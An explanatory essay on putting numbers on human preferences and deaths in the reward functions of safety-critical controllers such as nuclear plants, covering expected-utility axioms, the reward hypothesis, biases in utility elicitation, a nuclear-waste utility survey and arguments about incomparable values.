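# Putting Numbers on Human Preferences and Human Lives in Safety-Critical Control

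## How an automatic controller uses numbers for good and bad outcomes

An automatic controller reads measurements from a machine and adjusts the machine's valves, motors or rods in response. Many controllers follow a fixed formula that holds a temperature or pressure at a chosen value. Others use a reward function, a rule the designer writes to give a number to each situation the machine can be in and each action it can take. The controller then picks the actions with the highest expected total. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill people, as at a chemical works or a nuclear power station. The reward function for such a system has to cover deaths too, so somebody has to choose a number for them. Economists, philosophers and regulators have argued over that number for decades. Some put a sum of money on a death, some think doing so is wrong in principle, and some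 would replace the price with a fixed limit on risk.

Reactor engineers have tried learned controllers since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). More recent studies use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They apply it to microreactors and to load-following (raising and lowering a reactor's output as demand changes). Several report that it tracks changes in demand better than a conventional controller with fixed settings.

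### Ranks and amounts

Suppose a plant operator ranks normal running above a shutdown, and a shutdown above an accident. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 3, 2.9 and −5,000. A scale that represents only the order of outcomes is called ordinal. An ordinal scale is enough for a controller when the outcome of each action is known for certain, because the controller can take the action whose outcome has the highest number.

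The outcomes of controlling a plant are uncertain, and an ordinal scale, which only ranks outcomes, isn't enough to compare uncertain options. *Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example. One option has even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option looks better. But the 5 only indicates that its outcome ranks highest, and a 10 would indicate the same thing. Replacing the 5 with a 10 raises the second average to 5, which makes the second option look better even though the ranking of outcomes hasn't changed.

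Averaging needs a cardinal scale, which gives the relative size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these gaps with gambles. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. They are offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that ends in either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until they have no preference between the two. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. The two scales differ as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and they lead to the same choices.

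Such a number is called a utility, and the questioning that produces it is called elicitation. Two people may give identical answers to every question about gambles even though one finds Amsterdam a torment and the other finds it slightly dull. Their scales have no common unit. This matters for a plant with thousands of neighbours, because one person's utilities cannot be added to another's without some further assumption.

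### The four axioms

The gambling method assumes that a person values a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, that a person's preferences among lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) must meet for this to hold.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Having no view does not count as finding them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching age sixty.

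Transitivity means that a person who ranks A no lower than B, and B no lower than C, also ranks A no lower than C. This rules out preferences that go round in a circle. The usual defence is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, ending up with A again but less money.

Under the independence axiom, whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to the choice between them. People regularly violate this axiom, though it sounds harmless. Many prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yet the two choices differ only in a 66% portion that both options share, which pays $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The French economist Maurice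 Allais published the puzzle in 1953, and decision theorists still disagree about whether the mistake is in people's choices or in the axiom.

Continuity means that, for any outcome ranked between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for sure. However bad an outcome is, then, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though many say that no chance of death would be worth $10 to them. Some people still refuse such trades when the lives at risk are other people's.

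If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any preferences that can be represented this way satisfy the axioms. The utilities are fixed except for the scale's zero and unit, which can be changed by adding the same constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number. Preferences can satisfy the axioms without being decent. A plant owner who cared no more about a death than about a broken pump could satisfy all four, and the death would then have a utility no lower than the broken pump's.

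### Rewards that add up

A holiday is a single choice with a single result. A controller acts again and again, and each action changes what it can do next. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the plant can be in, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function r, a starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. "Markov" refers to the table: the chances of what comes next depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards:

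V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ and a₀ are the state and action at the start, s₁ and a₁ are the state and action one step later, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The controller looks for the policy with the largest V.

A controller that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards will risk an accident to avoid a shutdown if the risk is small enough. Suppose a shutdown has a reward of −c and an accident has a reward of −D, both finite, with no discounting. An action that adds a probability p of an accident lowers the expected sum by p × D, so the controller prefers it to a shutdown when p is less than c/D. Increasing D lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Repeated small gains can also outweigh an accident, because enough of them add up to more than D. The designer's choice of numbers therefore sets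 a rate of exchange between any two finite rewards, even if the designer never calculated it.

Sometimes the trade-off rates can be calculated directly from the reward. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a power station scheduling task. Its reward is the negative of the total cost of generation, start-ups, shutdowns, missing reserve, and a fixed charge for each unit of unmet demand. Dividing that charge by the cost of generating one unit gives the most extra generation that the reward justifies to keep one unit of demand supplied.

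*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes a controller for a simulated polymerisation reactor, a vessel in which small molecules join into long chains. The controller earns reward for bringing concentration and temperature closer to their targets and a bonus for staying near them. Thermal runaway, in which the reaction heats itself out of control, carries a "hard penalty" of −1,000. The reader can calculate from this figure that an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of runaway lowers expected reward by one point, so an action that adds this risk still raises expected reward if it gains more than one point in other ways.

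*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) describes a controller that winds down the hot plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion machine. Its "hard" limits are large penalties in the reward, while its "soft" limits are small ones. The controller can therefore still break a hard limit if it gains enough reward elsewhere to outweigh the penalty. According to the paper, most practical software for constrained problems handles limits this way.

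If an accident carries an infinite penalty, every action with any chance of causing one scores minus infinity, so the controller cannot distinguish a reckless action from a cautious one. The controller's exchange rates between outcomes correspond to the continuity axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify continuity as the axiom that makes one number per outcome sufficient. Someone who considers an outcome infinitely bad needs a two-part reward.

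### When one reward is enough

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. It defines a goal as a set of preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between them.

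If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the utility gained by adding that step to everything before it. This reward may depend on the whole past, in which case a controller would need a complete record of the plant's operation to compute it. Engineers want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures and a step t that could come before either of them. Under the axiom, putting t in front of both futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of futures. The step can weaken a preference or wipe it out, as the end of a task does, but it cannot turn the preference round. Their theorem is that a goal fits a Markov reward if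 and only if it satisfies all five axioms. The utility of a history h with the step t in front of it is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

and repeating this for each step in turn produces a discounted sum like the one in V, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The proof is short. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0, and call the utility of t on its own r(t). Applying the axiom to h and the empty history yields the equation. Since the empty history has settled where zero lies, the designer has only the unit of reward left to choose.

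Goals that fail the test are easy to find. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already given an example with two states and two actions, in which the task is to choose a different action in each state and either assignment is acceptable. Any Markov reward that makes both of those policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action twice. When they drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, almost every setting they tried included some sets that no Markov reward could express. Adding memory to the state often solves the problem. For example, if the steel of a reactor vessel tolerates only a limited number of rapid coolings, the tenth may do more harm than the first. A reward based only on the present temperature doesn't account for this difference, but one that also uses a count of past coolings can. Goals that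 cap the chance of an accident are harder to handle, because they can violate independence and continuity.

The theorem is conditional, so it does not prove that a suitable reward exists for every plant. Bowling and colleagues know of the experiments in which people depart from the axioms, and they reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving rationally in pursuit of it. That is fair, but it helps only a designer who can express the goal. Their method for building a reward from preferences sorts the outcomes from worst to best, then finds, for each outcome, the odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst is just as good. Somebody has to make those comparisons. Abel and colleagues repeat a complaint from an earlier paper by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor, and a reactor's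 designer has to consider much worse outcomes.

### A plant decision

In a hypothetical case, a controller at a nuclear plant can either shut the plant down, which costs $1 million, or keep it running, which adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The case leaves out injuries, evacuations and property damage, including the loss of the plant itself. Each death counts equally, so 1,000 deaths are a thousand times as bad as one.

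Continuing to run saves $1 million but adds 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths. On average, 10,000 such decisions would lead to one accident that kills 1,000 people. If each death is valued at v dollars, continuing to run has an expected cost of 0.1 × v, while shutting down has a certain cost of $1 million. The two costs are equal when v is $10 million, which is the break-even value. In a reward function measured in millions of dollars, this value corresponds to −1 for the shutdown and −10,000 for the accident.

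The break-even value is only as accurate as the risk estimate used to calculate it. With an added accident risk of 1 in 10,000, a controller keeps running for any v below $10 million and shuts down for any v above it, whether v came from a regulator's official value per death, a survey or the designer's own guess. If the added risk were 1 in 100,000, the break-even value would be $100 million.

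## Methods of asking people for numerical utilities, and their errors

A designer who needs the value v for the plant decision can ask people for it, using one of several procedures that psychologists and economists have developed. In theory the procedures should all give the same utilities, because anyone who satisfies the four axioms has a single set of them, apart from the choice of zero and unit. In practice the same person gives different numbers under different procedures, and the differences can be large enough to reverse the plant decision.

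### Direct rating

In direct rating, the quickest procedure, an analyst asks someone to rate the worst outcome 0, the best outcome 100, and everything else in between. The analyst then uses the ratings as utilities without further calculation. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, object that no theory justifies this step. A person can obey every axiom and still rate the outcomes in the right order but with the wrong gaps between them.

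Errors in the gaps between ratings matter a great deal when one outcome is a disaster. Suppose an operator rates the accident at 0, a shutdown at 90 and normal running at 100. If these ratings are treated as utilities, the accident is only ten times as bad as the shutdown, so a controller would accept up to a 10% chance of the accident to avoid shutting down. With deaths valued at $10 million each, the shutdown in the plant decision should be rated 99.99, which hardly anyone would write on a 100-point scale.

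The other items on the list affect ratings too. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) skewed the sets of gambles that people judged and found that this changed the spacing of the judgements but hardly changed their order. Such judgements can still be used to rank options, but they are unsuitable for a controller that depends on the spacing.

### The standard gamble

The standard gamble finds the odds at which a person considers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes as good as getting the middling outcome for certain. This is the method that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

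Applied to death, the choice is between a sure loss of $100 and a gamble with a small risk q of dying and no loss of money otherwise. If D is the money value of avoiding the death, the options are equally good when 100 = q × D, so D = 100/q. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 puts D at $10 million, while someone who would accept up to 1 in 10,000 puts it at $1 million. On a scale where death is 0 and life with the $100 is 1, losing the $100 has a utility of 0.99999 for the first person and 0.9999 for the second.

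Both risks feel like almost none, and a person could easily give either answer on different days. Yet $10 million is the break-even value in the plant decision, and at $1 million the controller keeps running. (Using the answer this way also assumes that people's trades with their own lives are a guide to risks imposed on others.)

Asking about a larger sum of money raises the risk to a size that people can picture. If someone would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to avoid losing $10,000, the implied value of their life is also $10 million. But $10,000 is a serious loss to many households, and a hundred losses of $100 need not be as bad as one loss of $10,000, so dividing the sum by the risk becomes less reliable as the sum grows.

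People also give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, according to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. If someone treats a risk of 1 in 100,000 as if it were 1 in 10,000, an analyst who divides by the true probability gets a value for the death that is ten times too high. But *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) reports that the size and direction of the error depend on the probability in the gamble and the gap between the outcomes, and can change when people see an explicit starting figure.

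A related method is to ask people how much money they would give up for a stated increase in their chance of surviving. Linnerooth (1975), in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, noted that early questionnaires of this kind had produced no definitive results, partly because people found it hard to give meaningful answers. She also showed that in a simple model the sum grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, so an answer given at a low risk of death cannot be used for a high one.

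### The time trade-off

Health researchers developed the time trade-off in the 1970s to compare states of illness. It doesn't use probabilities. The analyst asks, for example, how many years in full health would be as good as ten years on kidney dialysis. If the answer is seven, the utility of life on dialysis is 7/10, or 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

The division is correct only if every year counts equally. Many people care less about distant years than near ones. For them, giving up the last three years of ten means losing less than 30% of the value, so the computed utility is too low. Other people won't give up any time, even to escape an illness they describe as bad, so the illness gets a utility of 1, the same as perfect health.

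For a nuclear plant, the time trade-off can help to compare a radiation injury with a death. It cannot compare a death with the cost of a shutdown, because the method assigns death a utility of zero and its questions don't involve money.

### Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe designed a method in which the probability cancels out. Suppose an analyst offers a person two bets on tomorrow's weather. The first pays nothing if it rains and $200 if it stays dry. The second pays x if it rains and $100 if it stays dry. The person says which x makes the bets equally good, say $150. The analyst then raises the rain payment in the first bet from nothing to $150 and asks again, and the person answers $330.

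Write π for whatever chance of rain the person has in mind, and u for utility. The two answers give

π × [u(150) − u(0)] = (1 − π) × [u(200) − u(100)]

π × [u(330) − u(150)] = (1 − π) × [u(200) − u(100)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from $0 to $150 adds as much utility as the step from $150 to $330. Each further answer gives another step of equal utility. The analyst doesn't need to know π, which can even be a distorted probability as long as the person distorts it the same way each time.

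The method takes more questions than a standard gamble and uses more complicated bets. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so a careless early reply shifts everything after it. The equal steps apply only to amounts of one thing, such as money or years of life. They could show whether the second 500 deaths in an accident seem as bad as the first 500, but relating deaths to dollars would require a further comparison.

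In one experiment, Wakker and Deneffe asked 54 people to imagine that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose immediately between two operations. They were doctoral students in economics, psychology undergraduates and medical residents, all familiar with probabilities. A second experiment used money. People seemed more averse to risk over years of life than over money when the older methods were used, but the trade-off method produced utility curves with similar shapes for both. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution about life came mostly from larger departures from expected utility, such as distorting probabilities.

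If that is right, a designer who takes a number from a standard gamble may build people's misjudgement of risk into the reward. The controller then multiplies that number by its own, undistorted probabilities and acts more or less cautiously than people wanted.

### Swing weighting

An accident can kill people, contaminate land and cost money, and asking about every combination of these outcomes would take far too long. In swing weighting, the person considers changes to one attribute at a time. The analyst describes a plan with the worst outcome on every attribute and asks which single attribute the person would most like to swing from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. The person then scores the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each score by the total to get the weights.

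Suppose deaths range from 1,000 to 0 and cost ranges from $1 billion to nothing, and someone gives the swing in deaths a weight of 100 and the swing in cost a weight of 50. Avoiding 1,000 deaths is then worth $2 billion, or $2 million per death. If the worst case were 100 deaths, the swing in deaths would be a tenth as large, so its weight should fall. If the person still answers 100 and 50, the value per death rises to $20 million. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. The analyst's choice of worst case can therefore affect the final number as much as anything the person believes about deaths.

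### Preference reversals

Each of these biases could in principle be corrected if people had consistent underlying preferences. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether people keep the same order of preference when the type of question changes. They paired bets of nearly equal average value, one offering a high chance of a small win and the other a lower chance of a large win. In a typical pair, one bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the other had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

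In the first experiment, 173 male students looked at pairs of imaginary bets and chose the one they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Only 29 ever did the opposite, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose, and they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

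Random mistakes could produce some reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore built a model in which each person truly prefers one option in a pair but may misreport that preference, with one probability when choosing and another when pricing. In the model's best fit to the data, the two kinds of reversal are equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of responses.

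This result matters for attempts to recover utilities by computer. Two algorithms by Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen, described on the online forum LessWrong, treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a "true" utility function. Averaging many answers cancels out random deviations but does not remove an error that always points the same way.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment supported this explanation. Across 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible wins influenced people's prices but had almost no connection with their choices, and the size of the possible losses influenced choices but not prices. People in this experiment named the most they would pay for a bet, whereas the earlier group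 had named a selling price. Reversals were less frequent because buyers didn't overprice the riskier bets as sellers had.

In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and three rounds of each question. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the work with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and reported the same pattern in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

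Many economists suspected that the finding came from poor incentives or a flawed experimental design. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it as it applied to economics, and published their results in 1979 in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, 56% of answers were reversals when no real money was at stake, and 70% were when it was. The increase may be partly due to how they measured reversals, but real money clearly hadn't removed the effect.

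Asking people to choose between options and asking them to price each option are both accepted ways to obtain utilities for a controller. But if one designer asked operators to choose between two emergency procedures and another asked them to put a price on each, the two designers could get opposite rankings.

### Differences between gamble questions

Even questions that use the same gamble can disagree. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, start from the equation behind all such questions:

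U(S) = p × U(G) + (1 − p) × U(L)

These methods compare a sure amount S with a gamble that gives a better prize G with probability p and a worse prize L otherwise. An analyst fixes three of these four values and asks the person what fourth value would make the two options equally attractive. The missing value is p in the standard gamble and S in the certainty-equivalence method. If the person maximises expected utility, their answers imply the same utilities whichever value is missing.

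Hershey and colleagues sorted 28 utility curves from earlier studies by the method used to obtain them. Below the person's target, where outcomes count as losses, 16 of 17 curves showed risk-seeking when the analyst had asked for the sure amount (a certainty-equivalence question), and 9 of 11 showed risk aversion when the analyst had asked for the probability. The curves came from different people in different studies, so the method might not fully explain the difference. But the researchers also ran their own experiments, and the published version, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), reports that certainty-equivalence questions generally produce more risk-seeking.

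The plant decision is a choice between a sure loss (the shutdown) and the risk of a far larger one (the accident). Utility curves from certainty-equivalence questions would favour risking the accident, while curves from standard gambles would favour shutting down. Expected utility theory gives the designer no basis for choosing between the two sets of curves.

Hershey and colleagues list further sources of variation, including the probabilities and amounts in the gamble, whether people take on a risk or transfer one they already have, and the wording of the scenario. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the effect of wording, known as framing, in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the first.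 Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although the options were the same.

A designer has to choose words to describe an accident. "Prevents 1,000 deaths" and "causes 1,000 deaths" accurately describe the two sides of the plant decision.

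### Insensitivity to quantity

A reward function needs a number that grows with the harm, but people's answers sometimes hardly grow at all. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues told separate groups that nets over waste-oil ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds, and asked what they would pay for the nets. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Dividing these by the number of birds gives a value per bird about ninety times as high in the smallest case as in the largest.

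Critics of the study point out that the questionnaire also gave the numbers as shares of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so respondents could reasonably have thought the problem was small in all three versions. Other surveys have found that people pay more for larger quantities, though often much less than in proportion. The bird study is therefore weak evidence that people ignore quantity altogether. But even a less than proportional increase makes a value per death unreliable, because the value changes with the number of deaths in the question.

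In 1998, Jane Beattie and colleagues reported the same failure in British surveys about safety. Many people offered the same or nearly the same sum for risk reductions of quite different sizes. If someone would pay £50 to cut a risk of death by either 1 in 100,000 or 3 in 100,000, the first answer implies a value of £5 million per death prevented and the second £1.7 million. Beattie and colleagues concluded that values from conventional surveys of this type may not be reliable.

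A larger sample doesn't fix this. If most people name a sum that feels suitable for a good cause, the average is a precise estimate of that sum. The value per death still depends on the risk reduction the researcher chose to ask about.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

Slovic and another psychologist, Baruch Fischhoff, conclude from such results that people have firm preferences about familiar things, such as what to have for lunch, but few ready-made answers about rare and complicated ones. In their view, people asked to price a death build an answer on the spot from details in the question, such as a starting figure, a unit of money or a comparison. If they are right, people have no true number in mind for a better questionnaire to uncover.

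Plott holds that people discover their preferences through practice, so their early answers are rough but become stable with real stakes, repetition and feedback. Some evidence from preference reversals supports this view. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in market and non-market settings. According to Collins and James (2015), these experiments made reversals less common, which Grether and Plott's earlier changes of method had not done.

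After their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences and explained the inconsistency to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the interviewer showed how he could take their points by selling them the riskier bet at their own price, swapping it for the safer one, and buying the safer one back for less. Two refused to change anything. These interviews can support either view, because the nine who changed their answers may have recognised a mistake or may have yielded to an insistent experimenter.

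Some answers about deaths are stable. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987) describes an experiment in which people rated air pollution policies by their cost to consumers and the illness and deaths that would remain. The ratings were quite reliable and changed little over two weeks. This is evidence against people answering at random, but it doesn't settle whether they construct their answers when asked, because someone who does so will probably construct the same answer when asked the same question again. A harder test is whether people's answers to two different questions are consistent.

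Plott's remedy also depends on informative feedback, which people don't get when they value small risks of death. A trader who sets a bad price loses money and sets a better one next time. But nobody learns what a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth by taking it repeatedly, because almost everyone survives every time.

Trevor Carthy and colleagues, in a 1999 companion to the Beattie study, tried to improve the questions with a chained method, which values preventing a death in two steps. They first asked what people would pay for a quick and complete cure of a non-fatal injury, and what compensation would make up for suffering it. They then used a standard gamble to compare the injury with death. If someone values avoiding the injury at $5,000 and would accept an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of dying in treatment to escape it, the implied value of preventing a death is 1,000 × $5,000, or $5 million.

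The money question now concerns a certain injury that people can imagine, which avoids the worst problem in the earlier surveys, where people had to price a tiny change in risk. The gamble still has the distortions of the standard gamble, and the calculation multiplies any error in one part by the other. If a person would accept a risk of 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the result halves to $2.5 million. That range is smaller than the one produced by a tenfold error between two tiny risks, so the chained method is better, but a designer would be wrong to treat its answer as a measurement like a temperature.

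### A utility survey for nuclear waste

*Decision Analysis for the Evaluation of Risk in Nuclear Waste Management* (Lathrop and Watson, 1981) describes how, in the late 1970s, a team working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to elicit utilities for radiation harm. The commission, which licenses reactors and waste sites, had to judge plans for burying waste that would remain dangerous for tens of thousands of years. Extra packaging, for instance, would expose today's workers to a little more radiation but protect people in the distant future.

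The team listed five kinds of harm: fatal cancers, non-fatal cancers, mutations, deaths soon after exposure, and impaired fertility. Each could arise in four circumstances: at work, among the public today, within two thousand years of sealing the site, or later. That made twenty numbers to get from each person. To keep the interviews to about an hour, Lathrop and Watson assumed that each number was the product of a weight for the harm and a weight for the circumstance. They also assumed that the weights stayed the same however many people were affected.

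An interviewer asked each of 58 people to rank the five harms and then compare them in pairs. Someone who thought a fatal cancer was worse than a quick death had to say how many quick deaths would be as bad as one fatal cancer. The interviewer asked similar questions to compare the same harm now and in the far future. Finally, he used a set of gambles to test attitudes to uncertainty.

Half of those interviewed preferred a 1% chance of 100 fatal cancers to one fatal cancer for certain. About a quarter preferred the single certain cancer, and a quarter had no preference. Lathrop and Watson noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the public's apparent dread of catastrophes. If the plant decision followed the answers of the half who preferred the gamble, an accident that kills 1,000 people would count as less than a thousand times as bad as one death. But the question offered a choice between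 a sure loss and a gamble, and Tversky and Kahneman's subjects also gambled with deaths when given that kind of choice. The answers may therefore reflect the wording more than people's views on catastrophes. In the end, the team used a simple sum in which every additional case counted equally.

More than half of the respondents also considered a mutation at least as bad as a fatal cancer. The interviewer's example of a mutation's effect was a person with a mental disability who would need some extra care throughout life. A different example might well have changed the answer.

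Utilities from different people have no common unit, so the team set one by giving a single fatal cancer in a member of the public today the value 1 on everybody's scale. They combined the answers within four groups and left the commission to weigh the groups against each other. They illustrated how the results could be used with an invented rule requiring more packaging, for which two laboratory staff had supplied example probabilities. They compared the site, both with and without the rule, to an invented limit of 65,000 person-rem on the total dose to workers (person-rem measures radiation dose added up over everyone exposed).

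| Group | People interviewed | Benefit of the rule, in equivalent fatal cancers prevented | Site acceptable under the example limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National advisors | 13 | 0.44 | Only with the rule |
| Concerned citizens | 33 | 1.8 | No, with or without the rule |
| Nuclear power opponents | 7 | 0.96 | Only with the rule |
| Nuclear power advocates | 5 | 0.05 | Yes, with or without the rule |

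The same rule was worth 36 times as much to the citizens as to the advocates. The two groups disagreed mostly about harm to later generations, to which the advocates gave very little weight and the citizens a great deal. A plain count of expected deaths prevented came to 0.23, which matched none of the groups' figures. Lathrop and Watson take this as proof that counting deaths is no more neutral than the alternatives, because it gives non-fatal harm no weight and treats a death in ten thousand years like a death today.

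Five advocates and seven opponents are too few to show much about those groups at large. Lathrop and Watson also had doubts about the individual answers, citing Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein on how the values people express shift with time and the type of question. They would have liked about two days with each person. They call the utilities "first approximations only" and recommend the method to the commission on condition that someone develops it further.

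Their main defence is that regulators cannot avoid weighing present harm against future harm. Anyone who approves or rejects a burial site has done so, whether or not they wrote down the weights. This defence has some merit. Clausen, Fraley and Denning (1980), in *Improved Methods for Incorporating Risk in Decision Making*, interviewed a sample of the commission's staff and found that few understood formal methods well and that staff often tried to reduce risk without explicitly comparing the reduction with its cost.

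Writing the weights down opens them to criticism but doesn't make them easier to choose. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, admits that the utility approach supplies no answers. It breaks a hard question into simpler ones that are just as difficult to answer and that hardly anyone has had reason to consider before an interview.

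## Outcomes that people cannot compare or refuse to trade

Some people never give a number when an interviewer asks what price per death would justify shutting a plant down. They say they can't answer, for at least three possible reasons. One person may have a preference but need more time or information to work it out. Another may have thought it through and still find neither option better. A third may understand the question but refuse to trade money against a death.

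These answers look the same on a survey form but need different treatment. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley notes that systems that learn from human feedback usually treat "I can't say" as no information, or as a sign that two options are about equally good, and then build a complete ranking. He argues that people sometimes can't say because they are torn between aims that have no exchange rate, rather than because they are ignorant or indifferent.

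### The small-improvement argument

A follow-up question can separate being torn from being indifferent. The interviewer makes one option slightly better and asks again. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses the example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a philosopher. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the same legal career without it.
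3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The richer legal career would then be better than the philosophical one, which contradicts the third premise. So the two original careers aren't equally good, even though neither is better.

Someone living near the plant might reason the same way about shutting it down. She thinks neither the $1 million shutdown nor running the plant with the added risk of an accident is better than the other. Engineers then find a way to shut it down for $999,000. She agrees this is better than the original shutdown, but she still doesn't think it's better than keeping the plant running.

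Critics such as Donald Regan reply that either one option is better or the two are equal, and she may just be unsure which. Chang answers with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, where all that matters is which tastes better to the drinker. The drinker has tasted both, so it's hard to see what fact she could be missing. Yet she may prefer neither, and making the tea slightly more fragrant may not change that. This reply is convincing for drinks but weaker for a career or a reactor, where there is much more that people may not know. Chang also describes a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She says critics must explain why such careful judgements would keep going wrong.

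She also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. In the plant's case, the shutdown is at first so cheap that it is clearly better than running on, and its cost then rises a dollar at a time until it is clearly worse. If a single dollar can never turn the better option into the worse one, then at some cost in between, the shutdown is neither better nor worse. If it were exactly as good as running on at that cost, taking off fifty cents would make it better and adding fifty cents would make it worse. The options can't be equal, because a difference of one dollar would then turn the better option into the worse one.

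A controller with a fixed value per death breaks the rule about single dollars, because a one-dollar difference can change its decision. Suppose it values each death at $10 million and expects 0.1 deaths if the plant keeps running. It shuts the plant down if that costs $999,999.50 but keeps it running if shutting down costs $1,000,000.50. Someone who believes in expected utility will accept this, since the line has to fall somewhere, but anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to doubt that one number can represent what people value.

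### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what it shows. Joseph Raz, who used it in 1986, concluded that the two options cannot be compared at all, which he called incommensurability. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) describes his view that some incommensurability comes from refusing to trade. On this view, part of being a good husband or wife is not even considering trading time together for money, and a person who names a price has misunderstood the relationship.

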